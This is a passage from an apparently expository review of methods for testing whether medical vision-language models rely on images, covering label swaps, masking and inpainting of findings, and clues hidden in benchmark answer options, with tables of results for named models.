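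- Under the opposite-label swap, it sees 45 patients without pneumonia and switches to "No" for 40% of them, or 18. It also sees 20 patients with pneumonia and switches to "Yes" for 90% of them, or 18. OFR is 36/65 = 55.4%.
- SSP is 55.4 − (100 − 74.6) = 30.0, which equals 90 + 40 − 100.

These numbers are close to MedGemma-1.5-4B's 76.1, 53.5 and 29.6. The model in the example keeps 45% of its correct answers because it overdiagnoses pneumonia. The scores would be the same if the disease name in the question caused this. The swaps therefore show that the image affects some answers, but a low OFR isn't enough to determine whether the text or poor reading of the radiograph is responsible for the rest.

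A score of 100 is also an unrealistic standard. Two radiologists who read a balanced set of 200 similar cases agreed with the labels 86% and 82% of the time, which would correspond to SSPs of 72 and 64. The models that use the image score well below both radiologists, and much of the gap may be ordinary diagnostic error.

### Differences between findings and patients

An average over 13 findings hides large differences between them. The four models that used the image changed 66.7% to 91.6% of their correct answers on pneumonia and consolidation when it was replaced. On atelectasis, the partial collapse of a lung, three of the four changed only 2.3% to 5.7%. If Lotfinia and colleagues had asked only about atelectasis, those three models would have appeared to barely use the image.

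A likely explanation is that the models always answer "Yes" about atelectasis. Qwen3-VL-32B, MedGemma-1.5-4B and the vision-only reference each answered "Yes" to all 35 MS-CXR questions about it. In the vision-only reference, at least, a fixed answer like this can't come from the question's wording.

Flip rates also varied between patients. Gemma-4-26B changed 61.2% of its correct answers for patients under 50 and 48.3% for those aged 70 or over, and the difference was even larger for the vision-only reference. Both also changed more answers on posteroanterior (PA) radiographs, in which the X-rays pass from back to front, than on anteroposterior (AP) ones, which are often taken with portable machines when patients are too ill to stand. The difference by view appeared again on CheXpert, but the difference by age did not. None of these comparisons adjusts for the groups' different mixes of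 findings, so they don't establish that the models read sicker or older patients' radiographs less well.

### A multiple-choice version

For their multiple-choice version of the swap, Gu and colleagues chose 40 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* whose correct answers depend closely on what the image shows. They replaced each image with one that fits a wrong option, which then becomes the correct answer. They searched Google Images for candidates of the same image type and body part, and checked by hand that each matched its disease label. The paper doesn't specify whether clinicians did this check.

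The table gives the accuracy of the five models, all from 2024 or 2025, with answers marked correct if they fit the image. The last column, calculated from the first, gives the upper limit for a model whose answers don't depend on the image. Such a model can't pick the new correct option more often than it originally got the question wrong.

| Model | Original image | Substitute image | Most an image-blind model could score |
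|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.3% | 51.7% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.8% | 47.5% | 19.2% |
| o3 | 76.7% | 52.5% | 23.3% |
| o4-mini | 71.7% | 37.5% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 41.7% | 63.3% |

Gu and colleagues interpret the drops of 24 to 34 points as evidence of brittle associations between images and answers rather than real integration of image and text. But the scores with substitute images are also strong evidence that most of these models use the image. GPT-5 scored 35 points higher than a model with the same original accuracy could have scored without using the image. For o4-mini the margin is only 9 points, which is weak evidence from 40 questions. For GPT-4o, the highest score possible without using the image is too high for the comparison to be informative.

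Gu and colleagues also convert each fall in accuracy into a robustness score, which is 1 minus the fall as a fraction and counts any rise as no fall. GPT-4o scores a perfect 1.00 because its accuracy rose slightly, while GPT-5 scores 0.68, even though GPT-5 was right about the substitute images ten points more often. A score based only on the fall favors models that do badly on the original questions.

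This experiment lacks a same-label swap, in which another image of the same disease replaces the original. The substitute images may be harder to read, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge. The model may also have recognized the original images and recalled the answers, since the questions have been public for years. A same-label swap would help to separate these explanations from others. If GPT-5's accuracy also fell to about 52% with a new image of the same disease, harder images or recall would be enough to explain the fall. If it stayed near 83%, the text, or some difference between the old disease and the new one, would be a better explanation.

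In one of their published examples, the question asks for a diagnosis, and the original answer is Chiari I malformation, in which part of the brain extends below the skull. When the substitute image was meant to show a cerebral aneurysm, all five models answered "Paget disease", a bone disorder also among the options. These answers count as failures under the marking scheme, although all five had changed in response to the image. The models' agreement may also mean that the substitute was a poor example of an aneurysm. When a question has several options, it would help to report separately how many answers keep the old diagnosis, how many change to the new one and how many change to something else.

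### Errors in the labels

Testers can run labeled swaps without markings on the image or access to a model's internals, so they can also test commercial systems. The swaps require correct labels, however, and the radiograph audit relies on error-prone labels that software extracts from reports.

Label errors usually make a model look worse at following the image than it is. Let a be the share of replacements labeled "present" that don't show the finding, and b the share labeled "absent" that do. If the errors are unrelated to how the model reads the images, then

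measured SSP = (1 − a − b) × SSP with correct labels.

With 10% errors of each kind, every score would shrink to 80% of its true value. A perfect reader would score 80, and MedGemma-1.5-4B's 29.6 would correspond to a true score of 37.0. A model that ignores the image would still score 0, so random label errors can hide image use but can't create a false appearance of it. The errors might not be random for models trained on the same hospital's reports, as the MedGemma models were.

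The problem is worst for edema, a build-up of fluid in the lungs. None of the radiographs in the audit is labeled free of edema in MIMIC-CXR, so Lotfinia and colleagues used radiographs with an uncertain label as the "absent" ones. A model that answers "Yes" to one of these may well be right. To address this, they recalculated the results without the 78 questions whose original "absent" label was uncertain, and no score moved by more than 2.8 points. The recalculation still includes patients with edema whose opposite-label replacements have uncertain labels. The researchers agree that it would be better to have radiologists verify the labels on the images themselves.

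### What else changes with the label

A more serious objection is that two patients with opposite labels differ in many ways besides the finding. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax with a chest tube, so a replacement radiograph with pneumothorax is more likely to show a tube. Heart failure often causes an enlarged heart, edema and fluid around the lungs together. A model's answers could follow the label closely because the model responds to the tube, or to whichever sign of heart failure is easiest to see. Lotfinia and colleagues matched their replacements only on the label for the finding being tested, and they acknowledge that accompanying findings, devices or features of how the radiograph was taken might explain some of the changed answers.

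A model could get a respectable score from the radiograph's view alone. In the 200 cases that the radiologists read, 83 of the 100 patients with a finding had an AP radiograph, compared with 64 of the 100 without. A model that answered "Yes" to every AP radiograph and "No" to every PA one would have a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 36%. If the replacement radiographs had the same mix of views, its SSP would be 83 + 36 − 100 = 19, compared with 22.7 for Qwen3-VL-32B.

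Lotfinia and colleagues can address this worry because, for 680 of the questions, both replacements happened to have the same view as the original radiograph. A model that relied only on the view would give the same answer for both and score 0. On these questions, the image users scored between 16.1 and 33.5, and Mistral-Small-4-119B scored −1.1, with an interval that includes zero. Every system stayed in its category, both here and in the same check on 498 CheXpert questions, so the view doesn't fully explain the results. It may explain part of them, because the image users scored higher on the full set, between 22.7 and 41.8, but that difference could also be due to a different mix of findings in the 680 questions.

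The audit has no equivalent check for tubes, pacemakers or accompanying diseases. Testers could match replacements on more labels, but each added label leaves fewer patients to choose from. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) instead uses a replacement that an image-comparison model rates as similar to the original but that has a different correct answer. That probably reduces accidental differences, but two patients are never alike in everything except one finding. Lotfinia and colleagues also blacked out the regions radiologists had marked, which keeps the patient the same. They suggest that editing radiographs to remove the finding while keeping the image realistic would be a more faithful test.

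## The view that only the finding itself should be changed

A model can pass an opposite-label swap by responding to something that accompanies the finding, such as a chest tube. Gurram and colleagues argue that swaps and removals therefore can't show whether an answer about one finding depends on the visible evidence for it. A tester can instead erase only the finding, such as a polyp in a colonoscopy image, and leave the wire loop a doctor is about to use to remove it. A model that relied on the loop will still answer "Yes" when asked whether there is a polyp, which is now wrong.

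Testers can change the finding alone in two main ways. They can cover it with a black box, which requires only a rough location, or they can fill the area with artificial tissue so that the image looks complete.

### Covering the finding with a black box

Lotfinia and colleagues used the 452 MS-CXR questions, where the correct answer is always "Yes". They blacked out the box that radiologists had drawn around the finding and repeated the question. Because a black rectangle might affect a model's answer wherever it is, they also tested two versions with a rectangle of the same size elsewhere. The corner version places it in the image corner farthest from the finding. The matched version places it over similar anatomy, usually at the mirror-image position on the other side of the chest.

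They calculated three scores from the questions that a system had answered correctly with the original radiograph:

- Causal grounding rate (CGR) = share of those answers that change when the black box covers the finding
- Irrelevant-mask stability (IS) = share of those answers that stay the same when the black box is elsewhere
- Grounding specificity premium (GSP) = CGR − (100 − IS)

GSP subtracts the changes that a black box causes wherever it is placed, much as SSP subtracts the changes that any new patient causes. For MedGemma-1.5-4B and the matched box, GSP is 33.5 − (100 − 84.7) = 18.2. A model that never changes its answer scores 0 − (100 − 100) = 0, and a model that answers "No" whenever it detects a black box also scores 100 − (100 − 0) = 0.

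The results are in percent, with GSP in percentage points.

| System | CGR | IS, corner | IS, matched | GSP, corner | GSP, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5 | 94.4 | 84.7 | 27.9 | 18.2 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8 | 97.0 | 90.4 | 27.0 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5 | 90.2 | 86.5 | 7.7 | 4.0 |
| Vision-only reference | 6.3 | 99.1 | 97.2 | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

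The table omits Mistral-Small-4-119B, which answered only 25 of these questions correctly, and the two text-only controls, which never receive an image.

The four systems that use the image under the swaps also have a positive GSP here, with intervals that exclude zero for both versions of the control box. Covering the finding therefore changes more of their answers than covering something else, but the size of the difference depends on the control. A box in a corner may cover little anatomy and so change few answers. The matched box is a fairer comparison for a finding on one side, but it may cover real evidence if the disease affects both lungs.

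A low CGR doesn't mean that a system is answering from the text. The vision-only reference never receives the question's wording, and it had the highest SSP of all the systems under the swaps, yet covering the finding changed only 6.3% of its correct answers. For an enlarged heart, the figure was 1.0%, even though the two radiologists who checked a sample of the boxes rated every box around a heart as accurate. The reference's classifiers tend to answer "Yes" even to random noise, which may explain part of this. The black box covering the finding may also reveal the answer, since a box drawn around an enlarged heart is about as wide as the heart.

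CGR also misses changes that are too small to reverse an answer. Qwen3-VL-32B had given an average probability of 82.3% to the correct answers that changed and 93.5% to those that didn't. For the vision-only reference, the averages were 68.7% and 91.2%. Lotfinia and colleagues conclude that high confidence does not indicate that an answer depends on the marked region. A simpler explanation also fits these numbers. Covering the finding may lower the probability of "Yes" in many cases but reverse only the answers that were already close to 50%. A tester with access to the probabilities could check this by measuring how far they fall.

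### Imprecise boxes

The boxes are a weak point. Two radiologists rated a sample of 120, and one judged that only 58 covered the main location of the finding, while the other judged that only 47 did. Some findings also have several boxes on the same radiograph, and the test covers only one at a time, so another marked area stayed visible in 176 of the 452 cases. In the 276 cases with a single box, CGR was higher than across all cases for Gemma-4-26B (37.6%) but lower for Qwen3-VL-32B (13.3%), so the extra boxes don't explain the low rates in general.

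A high CGR can be misleading, as the results for edema show. Covering the marked region changed 69.7% of MedGemma-1.5-4B's correct answers about edema, its highest rate for any finding. But edema often spreads through both lungs, and neither radiologist rated more than one edema box in the sample as accurate. Covering only the matched box changed between 33% and 58% of the multimodal image users' correct answers about edema. A tester who looked only at CGR would conclude that MedGemma locates edema especially well, even though covering almost any part of the lungs might have a similar effect.

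### Radiologists and the same boxes

The two radiologists scored 86.0% and 82.0% on the balanced set of 200 radiographs, while the eight systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. The radiologists also reread the 100 radiographs that had a finding, this time with black boxes on them.

Covering the finding changed 38.4% of one radiologist's correct answers and 13.3% of the other's. The multimodal models that used the image fell between the two, at 20.5% to 27.7%. A box in the corner of the image changed 4.7% of the first radiologist's correct answers and none of the second's. Both radiologists were looking at the images, so a rate as low as 13.3% does not necessarily mean that a reader, human or machine, ignored the image.

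One reason is that a finding often leaves evidence outside its box. Lotfinia and colleagues had told the radiologists to rely on whatever else was visible if a box hid the area they needed. Inaccurate boxes also contributed. The radiologist with the higher rate later judged 50 of the 100 boxes accurate, and for those cases the two rates rose to 62.2% and 24.4%, so the second radiologist still kept about three quarters of the correct answers.

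The design may have lowered both human rates. Black boxes appeared only on radiographs that had the finding, so a reader who noticed this could answer "Yes" whenever a box appeared. Each radiologist also saw the same radiograph without a box in another session and might have remembered it. There is no evidence that either happened, but black boxes on radiographs without the finding would have provided a check. The models answer each question separately, so they couldn't have picked up the pattern during the test.

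These results make it hard to say what counts as a good CGR. A model that needs the covered region should change its answer, but one that can also use the indirect signs should often keep it. A clearly positive GSP is good evidence that a model uses the marked region, but a low GSP has several possible explanations.

### Erasing the finding

When a black box covers the finding, "Yes" may still be the best answer, because the patient still has the disease and the model can detect that something is hidden. Inpainting instead fills the region with material that blends into its surroundings, which is meant to make "No" the correct answer.

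Gurram and colleagues built a test set called MedScope-Bench from 507 cases: 219 images with a lesion that experts had outlined and 288 without one. The images come from five public sources and include colonoscopy, chest X-ray, breast ultrasound, MRI and CT. The test uses four main kinds of image, always with a yes-or-no question:

- The original image shows the lesion, so the answer should be "present".
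- For the erased image, an inpainting program called LaMa fills the lesion's outline plus a margin of five pixels. The answer should be "absent".
- For the control edit, LaMa fills a region of the same shape elsewhere and leaves the lesion intact. The answer should be "present".
- The lesion-free images are unedited and come from the other 288 cases. The answer should be "absent".

A model can also refer the case to someone else or ask for a better image. Gurram and colleagues count a lesion as denied if the model answers "absent" or refers the case. Their main score is the evidence sensitivity gap:

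ESG = Pr(denied | erased) − Pr(denied | control edit)

A model that depends entirely on the lesion denies every erased lesion and no intact one, so its ESG is 1 − 0 = 1. Several strategies that don't depend on the lesion score 0:

- Always answering "present" gives 0 − 0 = 0.
- Always answering "absent", or always referring, gives 1 − 1 = 0.
- Answering "absent" only when the image looks edited gives r − r = 0, where r is the share of edits that the model detects.

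The last result requires the model to detect both kinds of edit equally often, which isn't guaranteed.

Like SSP, ESG is a Youden index, but its two images come from the same patient and differ only in which region the program filled. The subtraction matters because a model can avoid reporting erased lesions by rarely reporting any lesions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of six open-weight models in the study, had an ESG of 0.146. It reported 5.5% of the erased lesions but was right about only 14.4% of the images that did show a lesion.

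### Results for nine commercial models

Gurram and colleagues ran nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in October and November 2026. The second column combines original and control-edited images.

| Model | Lesion images answered correctly | Erased lesions reported | Lesion-free images with a finding reported | ESG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4% | 41.1% | 9.0% | 0.470 |
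| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.0% | 48.4% | 16.7% | 0.402 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 84.9% | 51.6% | 26.7% | 0.384 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.9% | 51.6% | 25.7% | 0.342 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.6% | 52.1% | 23.3% | 0.342 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.3% | 53.9% | 23.6% | 0.329 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 88.8% | 58.9% | 30.9% | 0.324 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6% | 58.9% | 27.8% | 0.306 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.8% | 61.6% | 27.8% | 0.269 |

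These nine models differ by less than 6 percentage points in accuracy on images with a lesion, so an ordinary accuracy test would barely separate them. They differ by about 20 points in how often they report a lesion that Gurram and colleagues have erased. GPT-6.1 Sol has the highest accuracy on lesion images and one of the highest rates of reporting erased lesions, a pattern that a general tendency to answer "present" would produce. All nine models still have an ESG well above 0, so the lesion region affects their answers.

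The question's wording alone can't explain the reports, since all nine models had asked for a better image when they were shown only a grey one. Gurram and colleagues conclude that removing or exchanging the whole image can't detect reports that arise only when the model sees an image of the right kind. This is true of removal but too strong for exchange, because an opposite-label swap also shows the model an ordinary image without the finding. The lesion-free images here provide a similar comparison. The models reported a finding in an average of 23.5% of them, compared with 53.1% of the erased images.

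The 30-point gap between those averages suggests that the models respond to something that remains after the erasure, such as nearby tissue, an instrument, part of the lesion or the edit itself. The comparison isn't exact, because the lesion-free images don't always show the same part of the body. In colonoscopy, for example, they show normal landmarks of the digestive tract.

The wording of the question also affects the results. For 105 of the 219 lesion images, the question was generic, such as "Is there an abnormality?", and "Yes" could still be correct if the image showed another abnormality. The models reported between 44.8% and 70.5% of the erased lesions when asked these questions, and between 37.7% and 53.5% when the question named the finding. The second range is fairer because another disease can't make "Yes" correct.

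Changing the prompt or settings did little to help. Gurram and colleagues tested Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on 150 cases with a cautionary prompt, solved examples, the highest reasoning setting or the highest image resolution. In every condition, each model still reported at least 36.8% of the erased lesions.

### Whether the lesion is gone

The models' answers are wrong only if the erasure worked. To check this, a radiologist and a gastroenterologist each read images from their own specialty without knowing which were edited. They said the finding was present in 16 of the 36 LaMa erasures. They accepted the other 20, answering "no" for 15 and "cannot tell" for 5. Gurram and colleagues had required that the specialists call the finding present in none of the 36, so the erasures clearly failed.

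Some of those 16 judgments may have been ordinary overcalling, because the radiologist also reported a finding on 5 of 29 unedited lesion-free images. But the rate was much higher for erased radiology images, at 13 of 29. Part of the lesion or its indirect signs probably remained in many of them. For example, a brain tumor can push aside surrounding tissue, which stays displaced after the tumor is filled in, and a breast mass can cast a dark shadow behind it on ultrasound, which remains after the mass is filled in.

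On the 20 erasures that the specialists accepted, the nine models still reported the finding 43.3% of the time (95% interval 31.7% to 56.1%). On the 16 that the specialists rejected, the models reported it 64.6% of the time. Leftover evidence therefore explains some of the reports but probably not most. The 43.3% rate is well above the 23.5% average for lesion-free images, although the two sets contain different mixes of images.

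An earlier check gave a less convincing result. Two trainee doctors read 32 erased images, and on 10 of them neither reported a finding. The nine models reported a finding on 26% of those 10 (interval 10% to 42%), about the same rate as on ordinary lesion-free images. The trainees were less reliable, since they also reported a finding in 23 of their 64 readings of lesion-free images. Still, the two checks together leave a wide range for how often the models report a lesion that is truly gone. Only one specialist has judged each type of image so far, and more radiologists are still reading.

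### Traces of editing

Inpainting can leave blurred or oddly textured patches, which could raise or lower the scores. If a model treats such a patch as a sign of a removed lesion, it will answer "absent" for the wrong reason. The control edit largely corrects for this, but it is always made away from the lesion, so it doesn't test whether an edit at the lesion's location has a stronger effect.

Gurram and colleagues tested this possibility on an early version of MedScope-4B, which they had trained on edited images. They took 143 lesions that the model had found in the original images and used LaMa to edit each one in several ways.

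| Edit | Lesions denied |
|---|---|
| Control edit away from the lesion | 4.2% |
| Ring around the intact lesion | 7.7% |
| Lesion erased, then its original pixels pasted back | 7.0% |
| Half of the lesion erased | 19.6% |
| Whole lesion erased | 86.7% |

Editing a ring right around the lesion had little effect as long as the lesion was visible, so this model was mostly responding to the missing lesion. With an older inpainting method, editing the ring had a larger effect, raising the share of lesions the model said were absent from 12.6% to 20.3%. This test was not run on the commercial models, and a model trained on edited images may respond to them differently.

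A patch could also have the opposite effect if a model mistakes it for a lesion. The control edit can't reveal this error because the real lesion is still there, so "present" is correct. A model that reported every patch as an abnormality would say "present" for both edited images and get an ESG of 0, the same as a model that ignored the image. Adding inpainted patches to some of the lesion-free images would show how often models make this mistake, but the main test contains no such images.

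The choice of inpainting program can also affect ESG. On 125 cases, Gemini 4 Argon had an ESG of 0.560 when the older method made the edits and 0.392 when Stable Diffusion, an image generator, made them. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.256 with both. Stable Diffusion may draw new tissue that looks abnormal. The radiologist called the finding present on 16 of its 26 erasures of radiology images, an even higher rate than with LaMa. Differences in ESG between studies that use different programs may therefore have little to do with the models.

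Gurram and colleagues also separately analysed the 111 erasures that were hardest to detect with a trained edit detector. On these, the ESG was 0.370 for Gemini 4 Argon, 0.190 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.262 for GPT-6 Astra, lower in each case than on the full set. The models may have relied partly on visible traces of editing when they answered "absent". But the least visible erasures may also have left more of the lesion behind, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. Unedited images of the same patient with and without a lesion avoid the problem, though few datasets contain them.

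### Findings that testers can't erase

Erasing a finding works only if an outline can enclose it. Gurram and colleagues left out 623 diffuse chest X-ray findings and any lesion that covered more than 20% of the image. Their results for MedScope-4B suggest that including these cases would have lowered its score. Its ESG was 0.758 on the main test but only 0.05 on a set of COVID-19 radiographs, where the disease can spread through much of the lungs and erasure may leave parts of it visible. Filling in the outlined area may also fail to remove the signs of a pneumothorax, which radiologists recognize by a thin line at the edge of the lung and the absence of the usual lung markings beyond it.

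Both methods also test only "Yes" answers, since a tester can't cover or erase a finding that isn't there. To test whether a correct "No" depends on the image, the tester would have to add a realistic lesion to a healthy image. An opposite-label swap tests both answers without editing.

Testers can sometimes make a local change without inventing any tissue. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) copied the tumor region from one type of brain MRI scan into another type of scan of the same patient. A tumor can be bright in one type and dark in the other, so the altered region no longer matches the tissue around it. A model that uses local evidence should detect the mismatch. But the tumor is still there, so this tests whether a model can detect an inconsistency, not whether its diagnosis depends on the tumor.

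### Local changes and written reports

Models that write whole radiology reports need a different scoring method, because a report can mention many findings. In *SHOVIR*, Ruffini, Salmé and colleagues (2026) covered marked regions of chest X-rays from two collections, MIMIC-CXR and PadChest-GR, and checked which findings remained in the reports of eight models. They call the failure a direct shortcut if a finding stays in the report when its evidence is covered. They call it a contextual shortcut if the model no longer detects a finding when a different disease is covered, even though the finding's own region is still visible. For example, a model might stop reporting fluid around the lungs when a box covers the enlarged heart.

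Shortcut behavior varied substantially between models and between the two collections, and the models that wrote the best reports didn't always rank highest for using the marked regions. It is less clear that every shortcut is a failure. The radiologist kept 86.7% of the correct answers when a box covered the finding, and by the definition of a direct shortcut, that would mean taking shortcuts most of the time. A contextual shortcut can also be reasonable, since an enlarged heart is a good reason to suspect that a faint shadow in the lungs is edema.

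Reports can also differ between runs on the same image, so testers need to measure this variation. *Closing the Perception-Report Gap in Chest CT Reporting through Autoregressive Finding Decisions* (2026) describes a test that divides a chest CT scan into six portions from bottom to top and masks one at a time. Among scans where the model had correctly reported an enlarged heart, masking the third portion removed the finding from 39.5% of reports, compared with 0.4% when the model was rerun on the unchanged scan. Random variation therefore explains almost none of the effect. For hernias, the losses were concentrated in the lower portions, which also suggests that the model was using the relevant part of the scan.

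A model may write good reports without much information about where things are. In *Do Clinical VLMs Need Dense Visual Tokens?*, Lechuga López, Rudner and Shamout tested their own version of LLaVA-Rad, which normally passes 1,369 image tokens to its language model, one for each small patch of the radiograph. Averaging them into one token left the model's baseline performance intact, and changes to individual regions had measurable but modest effects. The average still contains information from the patches that show the disease, so the model may still have used that information. But if a model relies on an average over the whole radiograph, altering one small region may change its report very little.

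Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models*, try to work around some of these limits by testing each phrase of a report separately. A second model proposes the region that a phrase refers to, and their program disrupts that region and has the original model write the report again. They treat the region only as a candidate because it may be incomplete or wrong. They also warn that a correct statement about a diffuse or absent finding may change very little when a small region changes, so they combine the change in the report with a separate measure of how well the phrase matches the image before and after the edit. If the second model can't find a region, the program disrupts the whole image, which again changes everything at once.

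## The view that the questions are at fault

Removal, swaps and local edits all leave the question unchanged. If the wording alone is enough to answer a question, a model that answers from it has made no mistake. It has used clues that the question's author left in the wording, as a test-wise student would. On this view, the remedy is a better set of questions.

Wang and colleagues make the most detailed case that the questions are at fault. They object to how people interpret benchmark scores, and use "reasoning inflation" for the habit of treating a score as evidence of reasoning from images when some of the correct answers could have been reached another way. They make no claim about what happens inside a model.

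### Where the accuracy comes from

Wang and colleagues collected 7,706 multiple-choice questions from six medical sets and gave them to 13 configurations of open-weight models from the MedGemma and Qwen families. A model that can run with or without extended reasoning counts as two configurations. Each configuration answered every question with four different combinations of input. The last column of the table shows results for MedQA-MM, which consists of 1,000 questions that the researchers later selected from three of the six sets.

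| What the model received | Accuracy, all 7,706 questions | Accuracy, MedQA-MM |
|---|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 62.63% | 26.59% |
| Question and options (text-only) | 53.96% | 5.21% |
| Image and options | 43.84% | 28.47% |
| Options only | 29.71% | 12.33% |

Random guessing on the full collection would score about 22%. Providing only the answer options raises the score by nearly 8 points, and adding the question's text raises it by another 24.

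The image adds 14 points when the model has only the options, but less than 9 when it also has the question. Some questions can therefore be answered from either the text or the image. An ordinary removal test measures only the smaller gain, so it understates how much the models can get from the images.

### Clues in the answer options

Wang and colleagues tested whether particular clues matter by editing the options and comparing the scores before and after. GPT-5.4 wrote the edits and was instructed to keep the medical content and correct answer the same. Medical reviewers checked a sample of 150 and judged 142 fully valid and none invalid. Seventeen configurations then answered each original and edited question 20 times.

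- **Length (306 questions).** The correct option was longer than all the others. The edit lengthened one or two wrong options until at least one was longer than the correct one. Accuracy fell by 6.58 percentage points.
- **Absolute wording (101 questions).** Words such as "always", "never" or "only" made a wrong option easy to dismiss. The edit softened or replaced the claim while keeping it wrong. Accuracy fell by 3.50 points.
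- **Spatial and prepositional wording (101 questions).** Only the correct option had a phrase giving, for example, a location, source or range. The edit usually gave wrong options a similar form, such as "radiograph of the chest" for "chest radiograph". Accuracy fell by 4.77 points.

An edited question could be harder for another reason, such as new wording that makes a wrong option more plausible. There is good evidence against this for edits to length. Models chose the lengthened options 9.47 points more often and the untouched wrong options 2.87 points less often, so the errors moved toward the edited text. In a separate test without the image or question, shortening only the correct option made models choose it 6.79 points less often. The evidence is weaker for edits to spatial wording. In the 46 pairs where only wrong options had changed, models chose the edited ones 2.63 points more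 often.

These effects are real but small compared with the total text-only score. The correct option was the longest in 1,664 of the questions, or 21.6%. Even if lengthening a wrong option lowered accuracy on all of these questions by 6.58 points, accuracy on the whole collection would fall by only about 1.4 points. Text-only accuracy is 32 points above chance, so most of that margin must come from other sources, including clinical histories that narrow the diagnosis. Deleting the histories would remove the shortcut but also make the questions less like medical practice.

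### Reordered and unfamiliar options

Gu and colleagues found large differences between question sets. Without images, GPT-5's accuracy fell 13.3 points on the *New England Journal of Medicine* questions but only 3.7 on the *JAMA* ones. For o3, the drops were 13.9 and 2.1 points. Clinicians who rated the two sets independently judged the *JAMA* questions mostly answerable from the text. This supports the view that the size of the drop depends partly on the questions.

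Gu and colleagues also shuffled the order of the options in the 175 questions that clinicians had judged to need the image. This lowered GPT-5's text-only accuracy from 37.7% to 32.0% and o3's from 37.7% to 31.4%, while o4-mini's stayed at 33.7%. With the image, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 66.3% to 70.9%. They suggest that models had learned patterns in answer positions. That is possible, but GPT-5's text-only fall amounts to ten questions, and its rise with the image is nearly as large.

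The results are much clearer when wrong options are replaced with options from other questions.

| Wrong options replaced | GPT-5, text-only | GPT-5, with image | Gemini 2.5 Pro, text-only | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.7% | 66.3% | 37.1% | 67.4% |
| 1 | 33.1% | 69.7% | 38.9% | 72.0% |
| 2 | 29.2% | 73.7% | 35.4% | 73.7% |
| 3 | 24.3% | 86.3% | 26.9% | 82.3% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 90.9% | 17.1% | 92.6% |

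Irrelevant options make the question easier for a model that has the image, as expected. Without the image, both models' accuracy falls to about 20%, the rate expected from guessing, even though the correct answer is still among the options. The question's text can't have contained much information about the diagnosis, or the models could have used it to rule out the irrelevant options. The clue must have been in the original set of options. Perhaps the correct answer could be identified by its resemblance to the others, or perhaps the models recognized the set from a published question in their training data. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

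Gu and colleagues also replaced one wrong option with "Unknown". GPT-5's text-only accuracy rose by about 5 points. They interpret this as a sign that models eliminate options instead of admitting uncertainty. A model that never picks "Unknown" has four options left, so its accuracy from guessing would also rise by 5 points, from 20% to 25%. They describe the gain as consistent across models, but o3's text-only accuracy fell from 37.7% to 34.3%.

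Answer options can give away the correct answer even when no image is involved. In *ReMedQA*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) tested language models on written medical exams with four options per question. Some models scored above 50% with the question hidden.

### Why a text-only score of 5% is suspicious

MedQA-MM is Wang and colleagues' attempt at a cleaner set. They started with 4,432 questions and checked that the images were available. They then scored the questions for difficulty and dependence on the image, filtered out or repaired suspected shortcuts, and removed cases where a visible medical device gave away the answer. This left 1,000 questions, 22.6% of the original pool.

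The text-only score of 5.21% is far below the score of about 20% expected from random guessing, which is also what a model should score if the text contains no clues. Models can score that low only if they keep choosing wrong answers or fail to answer, so the low score does not by itself show that the cleaning worked.

Removing the questions a model answers correctly can produce such a score without improving any of the questions that remain. Suppose a model chooses answers arbitrarily but always gives the same answer to a given question. On 1,000 five-option questions with no clues in the text, it gets about 200 right. If those 200 are deleted, it scores 0% on the other 800, but a second model with different arbitrary preferences still scores about 20% on them. The 0% results from filtering with the first model, so other models shouldn't be expected to match it.

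Something like this probably happened with MedQA-MM, because scoring questions for difficulty tends to favor those that models get wrong. Wang and colleagues don't name the models that did the scoring, so it is unclear whether the same models produced the 5.21%. They also don't report a text-only score for any model known not to have been involved in the selection. Without such a score, the 5.21% is weak evidence that the questions' text contains no clues.

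The other scores fit this explanation. Given the image and options, models scored slightly higher without the question's text (28.47%) than with it (26.59%). That could happen if the selection favored questions whose text points toward a wrong answer. GPT-5.6 Sol classified 32 of 300 sampled errors as cases where the question's text had overridden decisive evidence in the image.

Selecting questions that models get wrong also tends to keep bad questions. If the answer key is wrong, a good model will fail with or without the image, and the question will look both difficult and free of shortcuts. When three medical experts classified 70 errors on MedQA-MM, they attributed 29, the largest group, to problems with the question or its data. Wang and colleagues warn against applying that share to the whole set, but it is high enough to justify checking the remaining questions.

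By contrast, clinicians picked the 175 questions for Gu and colleagues, and four of the models still scored between 33.7% and 37.7% on them without the image. The clinicians missed many of the clues that models can use, but their selection didn't remove each model's lucky guesses, which would have pushed its score below chance.

### Filters that depend on the models

Asadi and colleagues acknowledge this dependence in their own filter, B-Clean. Every model being compared first answers all the questions without images. The researchers then delete any question that at least one model got right and compare the models on the remaining questions with the images restored. They tried this with three models on MicroVQA (microscopy), MedXpertQA-MM (general medicine) and MMMU-Pro (academic subjects). The table gives accuracy with images before and after filtering.

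| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

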